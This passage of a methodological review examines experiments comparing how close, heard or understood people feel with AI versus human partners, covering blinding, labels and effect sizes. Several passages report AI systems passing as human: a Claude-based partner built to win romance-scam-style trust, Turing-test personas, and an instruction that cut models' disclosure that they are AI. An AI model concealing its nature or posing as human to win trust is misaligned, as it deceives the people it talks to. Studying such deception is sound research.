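| Small talk | 4.33 | 3.82 | 0.091 |
| Deep talk | 3.85 | 4.48 | 0.028 |
| Both together | 4.08 | 4.15 | 0.756 |

Overall, whether the answers came from an AI or a human made no detectable difference to how close participants felt. In deep talk, participants felt closer to the AI, contrary to the prediction. In small talk, they felt somewhat closer to the human, but that difference could easily be chance. The effect of the source differed significantly between deep talk and small talk (p = 0.005).

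To put the deep-talk result in standard units, the scores had standard deviations of 1.80 for the AI and 1.69 for the humans, or about 1.75 combined:

d = (4.48 − 3.85) / 1.75 = 0.36

Someone who had exchanged answers with the AI would report more closeness than someone who had exchanged them with a human about 60% of the time (0.36 / √2 = 0.25 on the normal curve), which is a modest advantage.

Even that may be too generous, because part of the gap existed before the deep-talk questions began. Closeness rose by 1.33 points in the AI group and 1.07 points in the human group. Subtracting these gains from the final averages gives starting values of about 3.15 and 2.78. At that point both groups had read introductions from the same set and believed that their partner was human, so the difference of 0.37 must be due to chance differences between the groups. In small talk, the human group started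 higher by about the same amount, also by chance.

The difference in gains is 0.26 points. The published test statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.1 to 0.6, which includes zero. Kleinert and colleagues also found practically the same gains for human and AI partners when they combined small talk and deep talk.

The researchers used final scores in their main analysis because a first impression already affects the first rating, so subtracting that rating can remove a real effect. This is a good argument for the second study, where some participants believed from the start that they were dealing with an AI. It is weaker for the first, where the introductions and the label did not depend on the source. The researchers registered the choice before the study, so they didn't make it to get a better result. A future study could correct for chance differences at the start by keeping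 the final score as its outcome and adjusting statistically for the first rating instead of subtracting it.

### 164 participants but only 12 partners

The deep-talk comparison has 164 participants, but they read answers from only 12 partners, six human and six AI. If one of the six people were unusually likeable, everyone paired with that person would tend to give higher ratings, so those ratings would partly repeat the same information.

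The size of the loss depends on how strongly ratings of the same partner correlate:

effective number of participants = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here N is the number of participants, m is the number per partner, and r is the correlation between two ratings of the same partner. With 164 participants and 12 partners, m is about 13.7. If r is 0.05, which is small enough for the ratings to look unrelated, the denominator is 1 + 12.7 × 0.05 = 1.63, and 164 / 1.63 is about 100. The study would then be about as informative as one with 100 participants who each had their own partner. A rough correction would raise the p-value for deep talk from 0.028 to about 0.09.

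Recruiting more participants hardly helps, because with 12 partners and the same correlation, even a million participants would be worth no more than 12 / 0.05 = 240 independent ones. Adding partners helps a great deal, since spreading the same 164 people over 48 partners would have made them worth about 146.

Kleinert and colleagues tested whether closeness varied by partner and found no significant differences (p = 0.356), so they analysed the participants as independent. The check was reasonable, and the true correlation between ratings of the same partner may well be zero. But with so few ratings per partner, the test can easily miss a correlation of 0.05. Kleinert and colleagues also recommend using more partners in future studies.

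The six AI characters raise a separate sampling problem, because one model produced them all from one prompt in one session. They are more like six works by one author than works by six authors, and a different prompt could have made all six more guarded.

### Did the AI win by confiding more?

Kleinert and colleagues suggest that participants felt closer to the AI because it disclosed more about itself. They measured *self-disclosure* with LIWC, a program that counts words in set categories. The score combines words about oneself (such as "I" and "my"), emotion, and social life (such as "friend" and "family"), relative to the length of the text. In deep talk, the AI answers scored 38.0 and the human answers 32.3 (p = 0.002). The answers did not differ significantly in length.

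Some of the answers fit this explanation well. When asked about the last time she cried, the AI's "Anna" described telling her mother about a breakup. The human whose answers appeared under the same name wrote that she generally doesn't cry in front of others, and gave an approximate date. A real person has a reason to be careful with such a question that an invented student doesn't. The human writers also expected somebody in the same room to read their answers, which may have made them more guarded than they would have been with a distant stranger.

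Participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more (r = 0.24), and they disclosed slightly more themselves when their partner did (r = 0.18). But the researchers randomly assigned participants to a source, not to a level of disclosure, so something else about the AI answers could have produced the first correlation. The AI partners had both higher disclosure scores and higher closeness ratings, so the two would be correlated even if disclosure had no effect. Given the published differences, this alone should produce a correlation of about 0.14, more than half of the 0.24. The partner disclosure scores all came from the same 12 partners, and participants' own disclosure was not significantly related to how close they felt.

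An alternative explanation is that the human partners were less consistent. PaLM 2 wrote its answers to suit its own characters, while the human answers followed introductions that their writers had never seen. For instance, "Sarah" said in her introduction that she lived in a shared apartment, but in the human version she later mentioned living with her boyfriend. Small mismatches like this could have made human partners seem slightly less real.

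A word count also can't measure how hard a disclosure is to make. When asked what she would change about her upbringing, the AI's Sarah wished she had spent more time in nature, while the human Sarah wished that both her parents had gone to therapy before having children. Most readers would find the second answer far more revealing, however often each used "I" and "my".

Researchers could directly test whether openness explains the AI's lead by randomising how openly partners answer. They could prepare a reserved and an open version of every answer, with the same facts and length, for both human and AI partners. If openness explains the lead, participants should feel closer to either kind of partner when it gives the open versions, and the lead should shrink when both are equally open.

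### Study 2: the same answers with an AI label

In the second study, Kleinert and colleagues tested whether people still grow close to a partner they believe is an AI. They recruited another 170 students and told them that they would interact with an AI. Some received the AI's deep-talk answers and others received the human ones, so this time the participants with a human partner were deceived. They compared all of these students with the 164 deep-talk participants from the first study, who had believed that their partner was human.

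Average closeness was 3.72 with the AI label and 4.17 with the human label (p = 0.028, d ≈ 0.25). Closeness still rose by about one point during the exchange among people who thought they were talking to an AI. They also wrote less, averaging 182 words compared with 198 for people who thought their partner was human. Kleinert and colleagues interpret this as lower motivation, and people who wrote more did feel closer (r = 0.26). But feeling closer to a partner could also lead people to write more.

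The claim in the paper's title, that AI outperforms humans "but only when labelled as human", is stronger than the evidence. Participants who saw the AI label gave both sources about 3.7 (calculated from the published averages), so the AI's lead did disappear in the sample. But the lead was not significantly larger under the human label than under the AI label (p = 0.155), so the results don't establish that the label made the difference. The second study also does not replicate the AI's advantage in deep talk, because its participants with the human label are the same 164 people as in the first. The label effect may also depend on the setting. In *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot* (2026), a dating scenario with 307 participants and only AI-written answers, the label made no significant difference to closeness.

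### Partners who respond

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 have participants converse live with a partner without knowing whether it is a human or an AI. None appears to have ordinary people discuss a problem of their own in one such conversation and then rate how heard they felt. The closest available studies involve either fraud or medicine.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could build the kind of trust that romance scammers exploit. Their 22 participants, mostly from a university community, believed they were getting to know two people by text message, but one of the two was an AI based mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Participants wrote to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days, and the conversations remained platonic. The human partners had six hours of training and followed the same general instructions as the AI. The researchers slowed the AI's replies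 to a human pace.

At the end, participants rated both partners on several established questionnaires. They reported more emotional trust in the AI (p = 0.004) and felt more connected to it during the conversations (p = 0.020). With 22 people, the second result implies a d of about 0.54, where d is the mean difference between each person's ratings of the two partners divided by the standard deviation of those differences. One participant called the AI a very good listener and said "it made me feel heard and understood", but the study had no separate scale for feeling heard or understood.

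This is a real advantage for an AI that could respond, remember and ask questions, but the sample is very small. Ten of the 32 people who started the study withdrew, and the analysis covers only the 22 who finished. The two partners also differed in more than their words, because the AI's software tried to restart the conversation after long silences and participants sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages. A partner who keeps getting in touch may win more trust than one who writes equally well but less often. Although participants were blind throughout the study, 20 of the 22 identified the AI once the researchers revealed that there was one.

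The medical experiments are larger. They test AMIE, a research system Google built for conversations between doctors and patients. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared it with 20 primary care doctors in 159 invented cases. Trained actors played the patients. Each case involved two live text consultations, one with AMIE and one with a doctor, in random order, and the actors did not know which was which.

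The actors rated AMIE significantly higher on 25 of 26 aspects of the consultation. The exception was acknowledging mistakes, which they could judge in only 46 cases. AMIE wrote more words than the doctors, but the number of turns and the amount patients wrote were similar, so its lead can't come from keeping patients talking for longer.

An actor playing a patient falls between a recipient and a third-party rater, because the partner responds to what the actor types, but the actor isn't ill and won't worry about the diagnosis afterwards. The doctors were also at a disadvantage because they don't normally hold consultations by live text chat, a limitation that Tu and colleagues emphasise. A blind test more or less requires text, since a doctor's voice or face would reveal the source, so making the comparison fair to the AI may disadvantage the doctors.

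Later studies of the system point the same way. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), patient-actors preferred a version of AMIE to clinicians for listening, putting them at ease and showing empathy. Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, extended the blind comparison to three text visits per case, with 21 doctors and 100 cases. Patient-actors and specialist physicians rated up to ten aspects of how the partner managed the illness. Typically, about half of the comparisons (49%) were ties or had no usable rating, while AMIE was ahead in 47% and the doctor in 7%. (These are medians over 51 separate comparisons, so they don't add up to 100%.)

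A summary that reports only AMIE's wins over the doctors, and leaves out the ties, makes the gap sound much wider than it was. Unlike single conversations, the repeated visits made it possible to compare results over time. In the specialists' judgement, AMIE's advantage in building a relationship grew from the first visit to the third, while the doctors' results stayed about the same. However, the specialists were observers, and three visits in a simulated case are not equivalent to weeks of real contact.

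In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), doctors spoke with patient-actors by video instead of typing. Patient-actors rated empathy after these consultations and after consultations with AMIE by video and by text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the doctors averaged 0.69, and AMIE averaged 0.76 by video and 0.70 by text. The difference between the doctors and AMIE by video was not significant (p = 0.472). The study had no doctors who typed, so it can't show how much typing lowered doctors' empathy ratings in the earlier experiments.

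## Checking whether participants guessed that they were talking to an AI

Participants who are not told whether they are talking to a human or an AI may still work it out, as many did in the Manchester and Durham studies, according to Durham University. If a participant decides halfway through a chat that she is talking to an AI, the researchers still count her as blind to the source, but her ratings now partly reflect what she thinks of AI.

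### What gives an AI away

Once researchers have slowed the AI's replies to a human pace, the remaining cues are in the text. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, measured several of them in three-minute group chats between 17 people and fairly small AI models. People wrote 5.3 words per message on average, and the AIs wrote more than three times as many. The AIs also sent about 3.5 times as many messages and made about half as many spelling errors. People told the two apart with 72% accuracy overall.

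Participants take longer to notice repeated phrasing. Zhan and colleagues found that AI supporters reused a tactic from one turn to the next about twice as often as human supporters, so a participant who suspects nothing after two replies may be fairly sure after ten that they are talking to an AI.

In a live conversation, Dana can also ask whether the other party is an AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how often models disclose that they are AI. GPT-4o did so in 13% of interactions and GPT-5.1 in 86%, so a team that repeats its study with a newer model could lose its blinding even if it changes nothing else. Adding the instruction "Never say you are AI" cut the rate to between 3% and 27% for every model tested.

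People also misread cues about whether they are talking to an AI. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had Finnish participants question a hidden person and ChatGPT 5.2, then say which was the person. When participants relied on language, such as slang or a missing comma, wrong answers exceeded right ones by 35 percentage points. When they relied on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, right answers exceeded wrong ones by 14 points. So casual writing is poor evidence of a human, at least when the AI has been instructed to pass for one.

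### Humans who look like an AI, and humans who use one

Participants may also suspect that a patient volunteer who writes in full sentences is an AI. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2025), participants talked with one partner for five minutes and judged whether it was human. They judged real people to be human only 67% of the time.

Participants who suspect they are talking to an AI are sometimes right, because their human partner is pasting in a chatbot's answers. How often this happens depends heavily on where researchers recruit. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two recruitment platforms, with about 50 people on each. Its checks flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk for using an LLM. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) linked the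 ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 submissions and reports that AI use was rare.

AI-written messages from the "human" side shrink the measured difference between AI and humans. If one in five human partners sends only AI replies, and the AI's true lead is 0.5 points, the study will measure 0.4. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports how researchers who had noticed AI-written answers in their own data recognized them. The most common signs were an AI-like style (64%) and overly fluent or generic text (43%), and about a third of these researchers mentioned close similarity between different workers' answers.

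Software can help with this check. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that leading models now rival specialised detectors at telling human prose from AI prose. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges pairs of chat transcripts, one with a human partner and one with an AI. The commercial detector GPTZero picked the human one 89% of the time, compared with 55% for the people who had held the conversations. When it classified single conversations, it was right about 77% of the time, which is too unreliable to accuse an individual volunteer but good enough to show that a group of them needs a closer look. Because the detector did so much better than the people in the conversations, its success is not evidence that participants noticed anything.

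### The chatbot whose messages began with "Bot:"

The best-known live comparison in which the AI scored lower on empathy, by Liu and colleagues, had weak blinding. They analysed 155 text conversations, 96 between a person and a chatbot and 59 between two people. Participants recruited on Mechanical Turk each read a news article, wrote a short essay about it, discussed it with a partner and then rated them.

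| Rating | Human partner | Chatbot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine empathy (1–7) | 5.42 | 4.04 | <0.001 |
| Sharing the participant's feelings (0–4) | 2.37 | 1.62 | <0.001 |
| Seeing the participant's point of view (0–4) | 2.66 | 2.33 | 0.025 |
| Relating to the situation in the article (0–4) | 2.70 | 2.04 | <0.001 |
| Closeness (1–6) | 4.23 | 4.28 | 0.82 |

If each conversation supplied one rating, the test statistics imply an effect size (d) of roughly 0.9 for genuine empathy and 0.4 for seeing the participant's point of view. Ratings of closeness did not differ.

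In the 2024 part of the data, participants also rated the conversation itself from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). In statistical models that account for how empathic or close the partner seemed, conversations with chatbots were rated more than a point higher than those with humans, though this advantage shrank as ratings of genuine empathy rose. The unadjusted difference in average quality is probably smaller, because participants rated chatbots as less empathic, and empathy and quality ratings tended to rise together.

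The "Bot:" prefix on each chatbot message may help explain why the chatbots lost on empathy here, although AI wins most comparisons of written replies. The researchers did not otherwise tell participants that they faced a chatbot. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group that was unaware of the chatbot, so they cannot measure the effect of this awareness. A general dislike of bots seems an unlikely explanation, since it should have reduced closeness too. But if participants doubted that software can feel anything, the prefix could have lowered the empathy ratings specifically, above all on the question about "genuine" empathy. That would fit the gap on the 0–4 items, which was more than twice as wide for sharing feelings as for seeing a point of view.

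The humans and chatbots may also have written differently. GPT-4o rated the conversations without being told which partners were chatbots, and it too gave humans higher scores (4.98 against 4.10). This is weak evidence, because its scores barely correlated with the participants' scores (r = 0.20 for human partners and 0.06 for chatbots), and it could tell whether a partner was a human or a chatbot 61% of the time. On another automated measure, the chatbots reacted with emotion more often than people did but showed less understanding of what the other person was going through.

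The chatbot's instructions could have produced that pattern. They told it to be highly empathetic, but also to write at most two sentences, stick to the article and not apologise too much. If the participant said hi, it was to ask about the article rather than how they were feeling. Two sentences leave little room to show someone that you have understood them, although an AI can do well with a short limit. *HEART* limited everyone to three sentences, and its better models still did well.

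The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models might do better in a short chat, but models of the same generation as these outscored doctors and crisis-line volunteers in the written comparisons, so something about this setting must have removed their usual lead.

Another problem is that the chatbot and human conversations mostly come from different years. Of the 96 chatbot conversations, 77 date from the 2024 data collection, while 34 of the 59 human ones date from 2023. Liu and colleagues describe randomising who opened the conversation, but not which kind of partner each participant got. They found the same pattern among participants who had talked to both kinds, which makes differences between the participants a less likely cause.

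The prefix and the wording of the questions together seem the most likely main cause, but the study can't separate their effects from that of the instructions. A follow-up could remove "Bot:" for a random half of participants and lift the two-sentence limit for an independently chosen random half.

### How often people spot an AI that is trying to pass

Most evidence on detection comes from the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In its three-party form, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. A judge who guesses at random is right 50% of the time. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes the largest recent series of these tests, which Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran with nearly 500 participants. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) gives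 the results of the 15-minute version of their test. The table also includes the Finnish test, which ran in May 2026.

| Test | AI | Judges who identified the AI |
|---|---|---|
| US, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5, playing an introverted young person | 27% |
| US, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5, without a character | 64% |
| US, 15 minutes | GPT-5, playing a character | 41% |
| Finland, no time limit | ChatGPT 5.2, playing a character | 47% (8% undecided) |

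The instructions mattered more than the extra ten minutes. The judges who were right only 27% of the time could tell that the partners differed, but they mostly took the AI for the person.

In the US tests, the researchers wrote the character the AI played, and Bergen doubted that models could work out on their own how to seem human. Segersven and Henttonen had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role instructions from the description of the game that participants received, and it still passed. However, their test had only 36 games. Judges were right more often than wrong by 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −30 to 36, so they may have had some real ability to spot the AI.

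These rates don't transfer directly to an empathy experiment, so a team has to measure detection in its own study. Turing-test judges know that one partner is an AI and spend the whole conversation trying to identify it, while Dana is thinking about her job, so she should be less likely to notice. But an AI is easier to recognise when nobody has told it to make typos or admit ignorance, and a supportive reply in a chatbot's usual style may be the most recognisable text it produces.

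### Asking for a guess and computing a blinding index

After the last rating, everyone in both groups should answer the same question about whether their partner was a person or an AI, with "don't know" as an option. They should then say how confident they are, what made them think so, and when they first thought so. According to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, most medical trials never check whether their blinding worked.

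Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, compare ways to summarise the answers. The Bang index gives each group its own number:

blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / everyone in the group, including "don't know"

Suppose that 60 of 100 people in the AI group guess AI, 25 guess human and 15 don't know. The index is (60 − 25) / 100 = 0.35. It would be 0 if there were as many right guesses as wrong ones, 1 if everyone guessed correctly and −1 if everyone guessed wrongly. By rough convention, researchers treat values above 0.2 or 0.3 as a sign that blinding may have failed. With 100 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.52, so the blinding could be borderline or could have failed badly.

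The index for one group can mislead when read without the other group's. In the five-minute test with a single partner, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. If the rest all answered "AI", the index is 0.67 − 0.33 = 0.34 for the human group, which on its own looks like a failure of blinding, and 0.46 − 0.54 = −0.08 for the AI group. Participants mostly tended to answer "human" whoever they had talked to. The two indices add up to 0.26, out of a maximum of 2, so the guesses were only weakly related to whether the partner was a human or an AI.

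The quality of the conversation can bias a late guess. In *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy*, patients who had received real or sham treatment said they based their guesses mostly on whether they had improved. Dana might likewise guess "human" because she felt heard. This is why *Expectancy Effects Cannot Be Neglected in MDMA-Assisted Therapy Research* recommends recording whether the unblinding was caused by a benefit of the treatment or by a giveaway such as a side effect. In a chat, the giveaway might be a reply that arrived too fast.

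Researchers can also vary when they ask participants to guess. In *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, a computer randomly assigned women to guess their treatment early or late. A chat study could ask a random tenth of participants after the third message whether they think they are talking to an AI. The question would make them suspicious, so the main comparison should exclude their later ratings. Because these participants are chosen at random, excluding them won't bias the comparison.

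### How far detection can shift the result

If 40% of the people talking to the AI realise that it is an AI, and this lowers their ratings by 0.5 points, the AI group's average falls by 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.2 points. The measured AI advantage is then 0.2 points too small, so a true advantage of 0.6 would appear as 0.4, and one of 0.2 would appear as zero.

That calculation assumes that nobody suspects the human partners. If some people do, and suspicion costs a human partner just as much, the error depends on the difference between the groups:

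error = drop in rating × (share suspecting an AI in the AI group − share suspecting an AI in the human group)

If suspecting that the partner is an AI lowers a rating by 0.5 points, and 40% of the AI group and 25% of the human group suspect this, the comparison understates the AI's lead by 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 points. If more people suspect the humans of being AI than suspect the AI, as happened when GPT-4.5 played a character, the comparison overstates the AI's lead.

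The drop of 0.5 points is difficult to estimate. A team can't get it by comparing ratings from participants who guessed "AI" with ratings from those who guessed "human", because a stiff, unhelpful conversation may cause both the low rating and the guess. In *The difference between 'placebo group' and 'placebo control'*, Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues (2023) developed a statistical method for estimating what a perfectly blinded trial would have found. They designed it for drug trials, where patients who recognise the real drug expect more from it and so inflate its apparent effect, whereas recognising an AI usually lowers ratings. A correction based on guesses is also reliable only if the ratings didn't shape the guesses.

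### Why researchers shouldn't drop the people who guessed right

To restore blinding, researchers may remove participants who guessed that they were talking to an AI, but this can make the groups less comparable. Random assignment made the groups comparable as wholes, and the people who guess correctly are not a random subset of them.

Excluding participants who recognise the AI can create a difference in ratings even when people rate AI and human partners the same. In a hypothetical study, 100 people talk to an AI and 100 talk to a human. In each group, 40 are heavy chatbot users who rate any partner 4 out of 7, and the other 60 rate any partner 5, so both groups average 4.6. If the 40 heavy users in the AI group recognise the AI and the researchers drop them, that group's average rises to 5.0 while the human group's stays at 4.6, giving the AI a lead of 0.4 points.

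Dropping correct guessers from both groups is even stranger because, apart from the undecided, the people left in the AI group think they talked to a person, and those left in the human group think they talked to an AI.

A team might instead drop everyone who suspected an AI, whichever partner they had. Kleinert and colleagues, for example, excluded participants in Freiburg who doubted the cover story. This applies the same rule to both groups, but the people who mistake a human partner for an AI may be the ones who got a curt volunteer, so removing them would leave the human group with its warmest writers. Dropping the same share of each group doesn't solve the problem, because different kinds of people may be leaving, as Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) point out in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*. The practice is common. In *How conditioning on post-treatment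 variables can ruin your experiment*, Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) examined 75 experiments in leading political science journals and found that 47% selected or adjusted their data using something the treatment could have affected. They warn that the resulting error can be of any size and in either direction.

Aronow and colleagues offer a way to calculate the best and worst cases for people who wouldn't have suspected an AI with either partner. If 40% of the AI group and 25% of the human group suspect they are talking to an AI, 60 and 75 people out of each 100 remain. Up to 25 of the 60 might have suspected an AI if they had talked to a human, and up to 40 of the 75 might have done so if they had talked to the AI. The researchers would therefore have to recalculate the averages without the highest or lowest 42% of the remaining ratings of the AI and 53% of the remaining ratings of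 humans. The resulting range is usually too wide to be useful.

The main analysis should include everyone who was assigned a partner, and researchers should publish each group's guesses. They can still screen people before assignment, when the partner can't yet have influenced them. If they also ask then how often each person uses chatbots, they can later check whether the AI's lead in empathy ratings differs between heavy users and people who have hardly ever read chatbot text.

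## Separating the effect of the words from the effect of the label

If a participant works out that she is talking to an AI, researchers can't tell how much of her rating comes from the words and how much from her belief about who wrote them. They can separate the two by randomly assigning the label as well as the source. In this *two-by-two design*, an AI writes half of the replies and people write the other half. Within each half, the researchers tell some recipients that a person wrote the reply and the others that an AI did. Two of the four groups get a false label, so the researchers need to debrief participants about the deception.

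### Reading the four averages

Suppose 400 people like Dana each describe a setback, receive one reply and rate from 1 to 7 how heard the reply made them feel. The averages in this table are invented.

| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| AI words | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Human words | 5.2 | 4.8 |

The *source effect* is the difference in ratings between the AI's words and the human words under the same label. The AI's words are rated 0.6 points higher under the human label and 0.2 higher under the AI label, an average of 0.4. The *label effect* is the difference in ratings between the same words under different labels. Changing the label from human to AI lowers the rating of the AI's words by 0.8 points and of the human words by 0.4, an average of 0.6.

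The *interaction* is the gap between those differences, 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 (or, equivalently, 0.8 − 0.4). Here, an AI label lowers ratings of an AI's words more than ratings of a person's. If the interaction were zero, the label would lower both by the same amount. Interactions are hard to detect because a difference between two differences has twice the standard error of their average. A team therefore needs about four times as many people to detect an interaction of 0.4 points as to detect a source effect of 0.4 points. This is why Kleinert and colleagues saw the AI's lead disappear under an AI label in Freiburg but could not show that the label was responsible.

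Whether the AI "won" in the invented study depends on which two averages a reader compares. Blind participants who assume that a person is writing are in the left-hand column, where the AI leads by 0.6. That column matters to a clinic whose doctors will send out AI drafts under their own names. But if Dana is deciding between a chatbot and a helpline, she will know which one she is writing to. She needs to compare AI words with an AI label (5.0) and human words with a human label (5.2), and there the human leads by 0.2. The second comparison follows exactly from the two effects, whatever the interaction:

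AI's lead with truthful labels = source effect − label effect

In the example, this is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so AI can have a large lead in blind ratings and no lead in everyday use.

### Recipients' own situations under true and false labels

*AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) introduced this design to research on AI and empathy. The researchers asked 540 online participants to record themselves describing a complex situation they were dealing with, and excluded 39 whose descriptions were too short. Either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat then wrote a reply. The human writers were told to make the person feel understood, and the researchers matched the AI's replies to the median length of the human ones. The original participants later returned and were told, truthfully or falsely, that their reply came from a person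 or from Bing Chat. They then rated it.

A Korean statistics course page, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, reruns the analysis on the team's public data on 455 people. The table gives differences in points on 7-point scales. The last column is the source effect minus the label effect.

| Rating | AI words minus human words | AI label minus human label | AI's lead with truthful labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling heard | +0.57 | −0.68 | −0.11 |
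| The reply was accurate | +0.69 | −0.32 | +0.37 |
| The responder understood me | +0.72 | −0.70 | +0.02 |
| Connection to the responder | +0.64 | −0.93 | −0.29 |

The words and the label both clearly affected how heard people felt. The effect was 0.32 to 0.83 points for the words (95% CI, d ≈ 0.41) and 0.43 to 0.94 points for the label (95% CI, d ≈ 0.49). The estimated interaction was almost zero (p = 0.94), so the AI label seems to have lowered ratings of human-written and AI-written messages by about the same amount. However, with about 114 people in each group, the study could have missed an interaction of up to half a point.

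Wakslak says in a USC press release (2024) that the two effects "essentially cancel each other out", which is a fair summary of the averages. When both labels were true, people felt about equally heard by the AI and the human (d = −0.08), though the confidence interval (−0.34 to 0.20) is consistent with a modest advantage for either. The other ratings under truthful labels were less even. Recipients tended to find the AI's reply more accurate (p = 0.051) and to feel more connected to the human (p = 0.18), but neither difference was significant.

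In a follow-up study, third-party raters judged the AI's replies to offer more emotional support than the human ones (5.76 against 4.64, d = 1.01) and fewer practical suggestions (3.28 against 4.31). The Manchester and Durham team found nearly the opposite, that concrete advice explained much of the AI's advantage. The findings may differ because that team measured mood and helpfulness, while Yin and colleagues measured feeling heard, and people who want to be understood may not want advice.

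The AI's replies were also very similar. Of the ten printed on the course page, eight begin with "That sounds like a very", including three that put "Wow" first. However, each recipient read only one reply.

### Nine studies in which an AI wrote everything

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants in which an AI wrote every reply and only the label varied (the top row of the two-by-two table). Any difference between the groups is therefore an effect of the label, but the studies can't show whether people would have written better or worse replies than the AI.

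In Rubin and colleagues' first study, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply from an AI or, supposedly, another participant. They rated the reply as more empathic when they thought a person had written it (d = 0.34). Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, repeated the study with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found d = 0.47 among 272 people after exclusions. The replication's sample is small enough that the true effect could be the same size in both studies. The effect also held when Rubin and colleagues varied the length of the replies, the delay and the model.

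The label mattered more for some kinds of empathy than for others. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* describes a set of studies in which researchers told the AI to emphasise understanding the person's feelings, sharing them, or caring about the person. Participants rated replies that emphasised understanding almost the same under either label, but they rated the sharing and caring replies as more empathic when they thought a person had written them.

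Some participants suspected that their supposedly human partner had used AI, although nobody had suggested it, and they found the reply less empathic and supportive. An AI had in fact written the whole reply. As with participants' guesses about their partner, this doesn't prove that suspicion lowered the ratings. Zhao tested whether the link between suspicion and lower ratings was stronger under the human label than under the AI label and found no significant difference. Zhao's regression does imply that, under the human label, ratings were lower by about 0.3 points on a 10-point scale for each standard deviation of suspicion (p ≈ 0.03).

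*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* provides better evidence because it in effect randomly assigned the suspicion that AI was involved, using a third label. Participants read advice labeled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. They rated the "human + AI" advice as less empathic than the "human" advice (d = 0.26), practically the same drop as for "AI" alone (d = 0.27). A doctor who openly uses AI to draft a message could therefore lose as much perceived empathy as if the AI had sent it.

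Rubin and colleagues also let participants choose between an immediate reply from an AI and a later one from a person. Many chose to wait, and Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that some would wait days or weeks. Those who chose the person expected them to understand better, share their feelings and care more. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted speed or were curious. Some participants chose to wait for a person who would read their story but not reply.

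### What people choose when they know who will answer

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) studied choice more closely and labelled every reply truthfully. In the first two of their four studies, participants imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died. For each situation, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or a deck marked "AI", read a reply from that source and rated it from 1 to 7. Five research assistants wrote the human replies, and ChatGPT-4o wrote the AI replies. The third study had 16 situations, half of them happy, and used the human and AI replies from the Toronto experiments, including those by crisis-line volunteers.

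In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives for which they would appreciate an empathetic response, and chose a human or an AI to answer each. They later received one reply from each source they had chosen. A different online participant wrote each human reply.

| Study | People | Human chosen | Effect size of the preference (d) | Mostly chose human / mostly chose AI | AI's lead in ratings |
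|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined situations | 152 | 57.1% | 0.44 | 61% / 25% | 0.89 |
| 2. Imagined situations | 196 | 57.8% | 0.65 | 69% / 16% | 0.84 |
| 3. Selected human replies | 195 | 62.1% | 0.71 | 72% / 11% | 0.21 |
| 4. Own experiences | 148 | 58.4% | 0.32 | 48% / 26% | 0.26 |

The effect sizes, calculated from the published test statistics, compare the average share of human choices with an even split. The ratings in the last column are for feeling heard, except in Study 1, which combined several questions into one score.

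The preference for human empathy appeared in all four studies, but it was mild. Participants chose the AI about four times in ten, and in the study of real experiences fewer than half of them chose a human for most of their situations. Curiosity may explain some of the AI choices in the card studies, since participants had 20 turns in which to try both decks.

The AI's lead in ratings depended heavily on who wrote the human replies. The AI led research assistants, who each had to write 40 replies, by more than 0.8 points, and the selected writers by about 0.2. In Study 4, the lead corresponded to a d of about 0.21 for feeling heard and 0.25 for perceived empathy, based on the differences between each person's two ratings.

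These ratings also have a weakness that Yin and colleagues' do not. Participants rated an AI reply only if they had chosen the AI, and they may have chosen it for situations where they expected it to do well. The comparison in Study 4 covers only the 119 people who received replies from both an AI and a human. It excludes anyone who chose a human all six times, and these people presumably objected most to AI empathy. This selection could help explain why Wenger and colleagues found that truthfully labeled AI replies were rated higher than human ones, while Yin and colleagues found a tie. The newer model is another possible reason.

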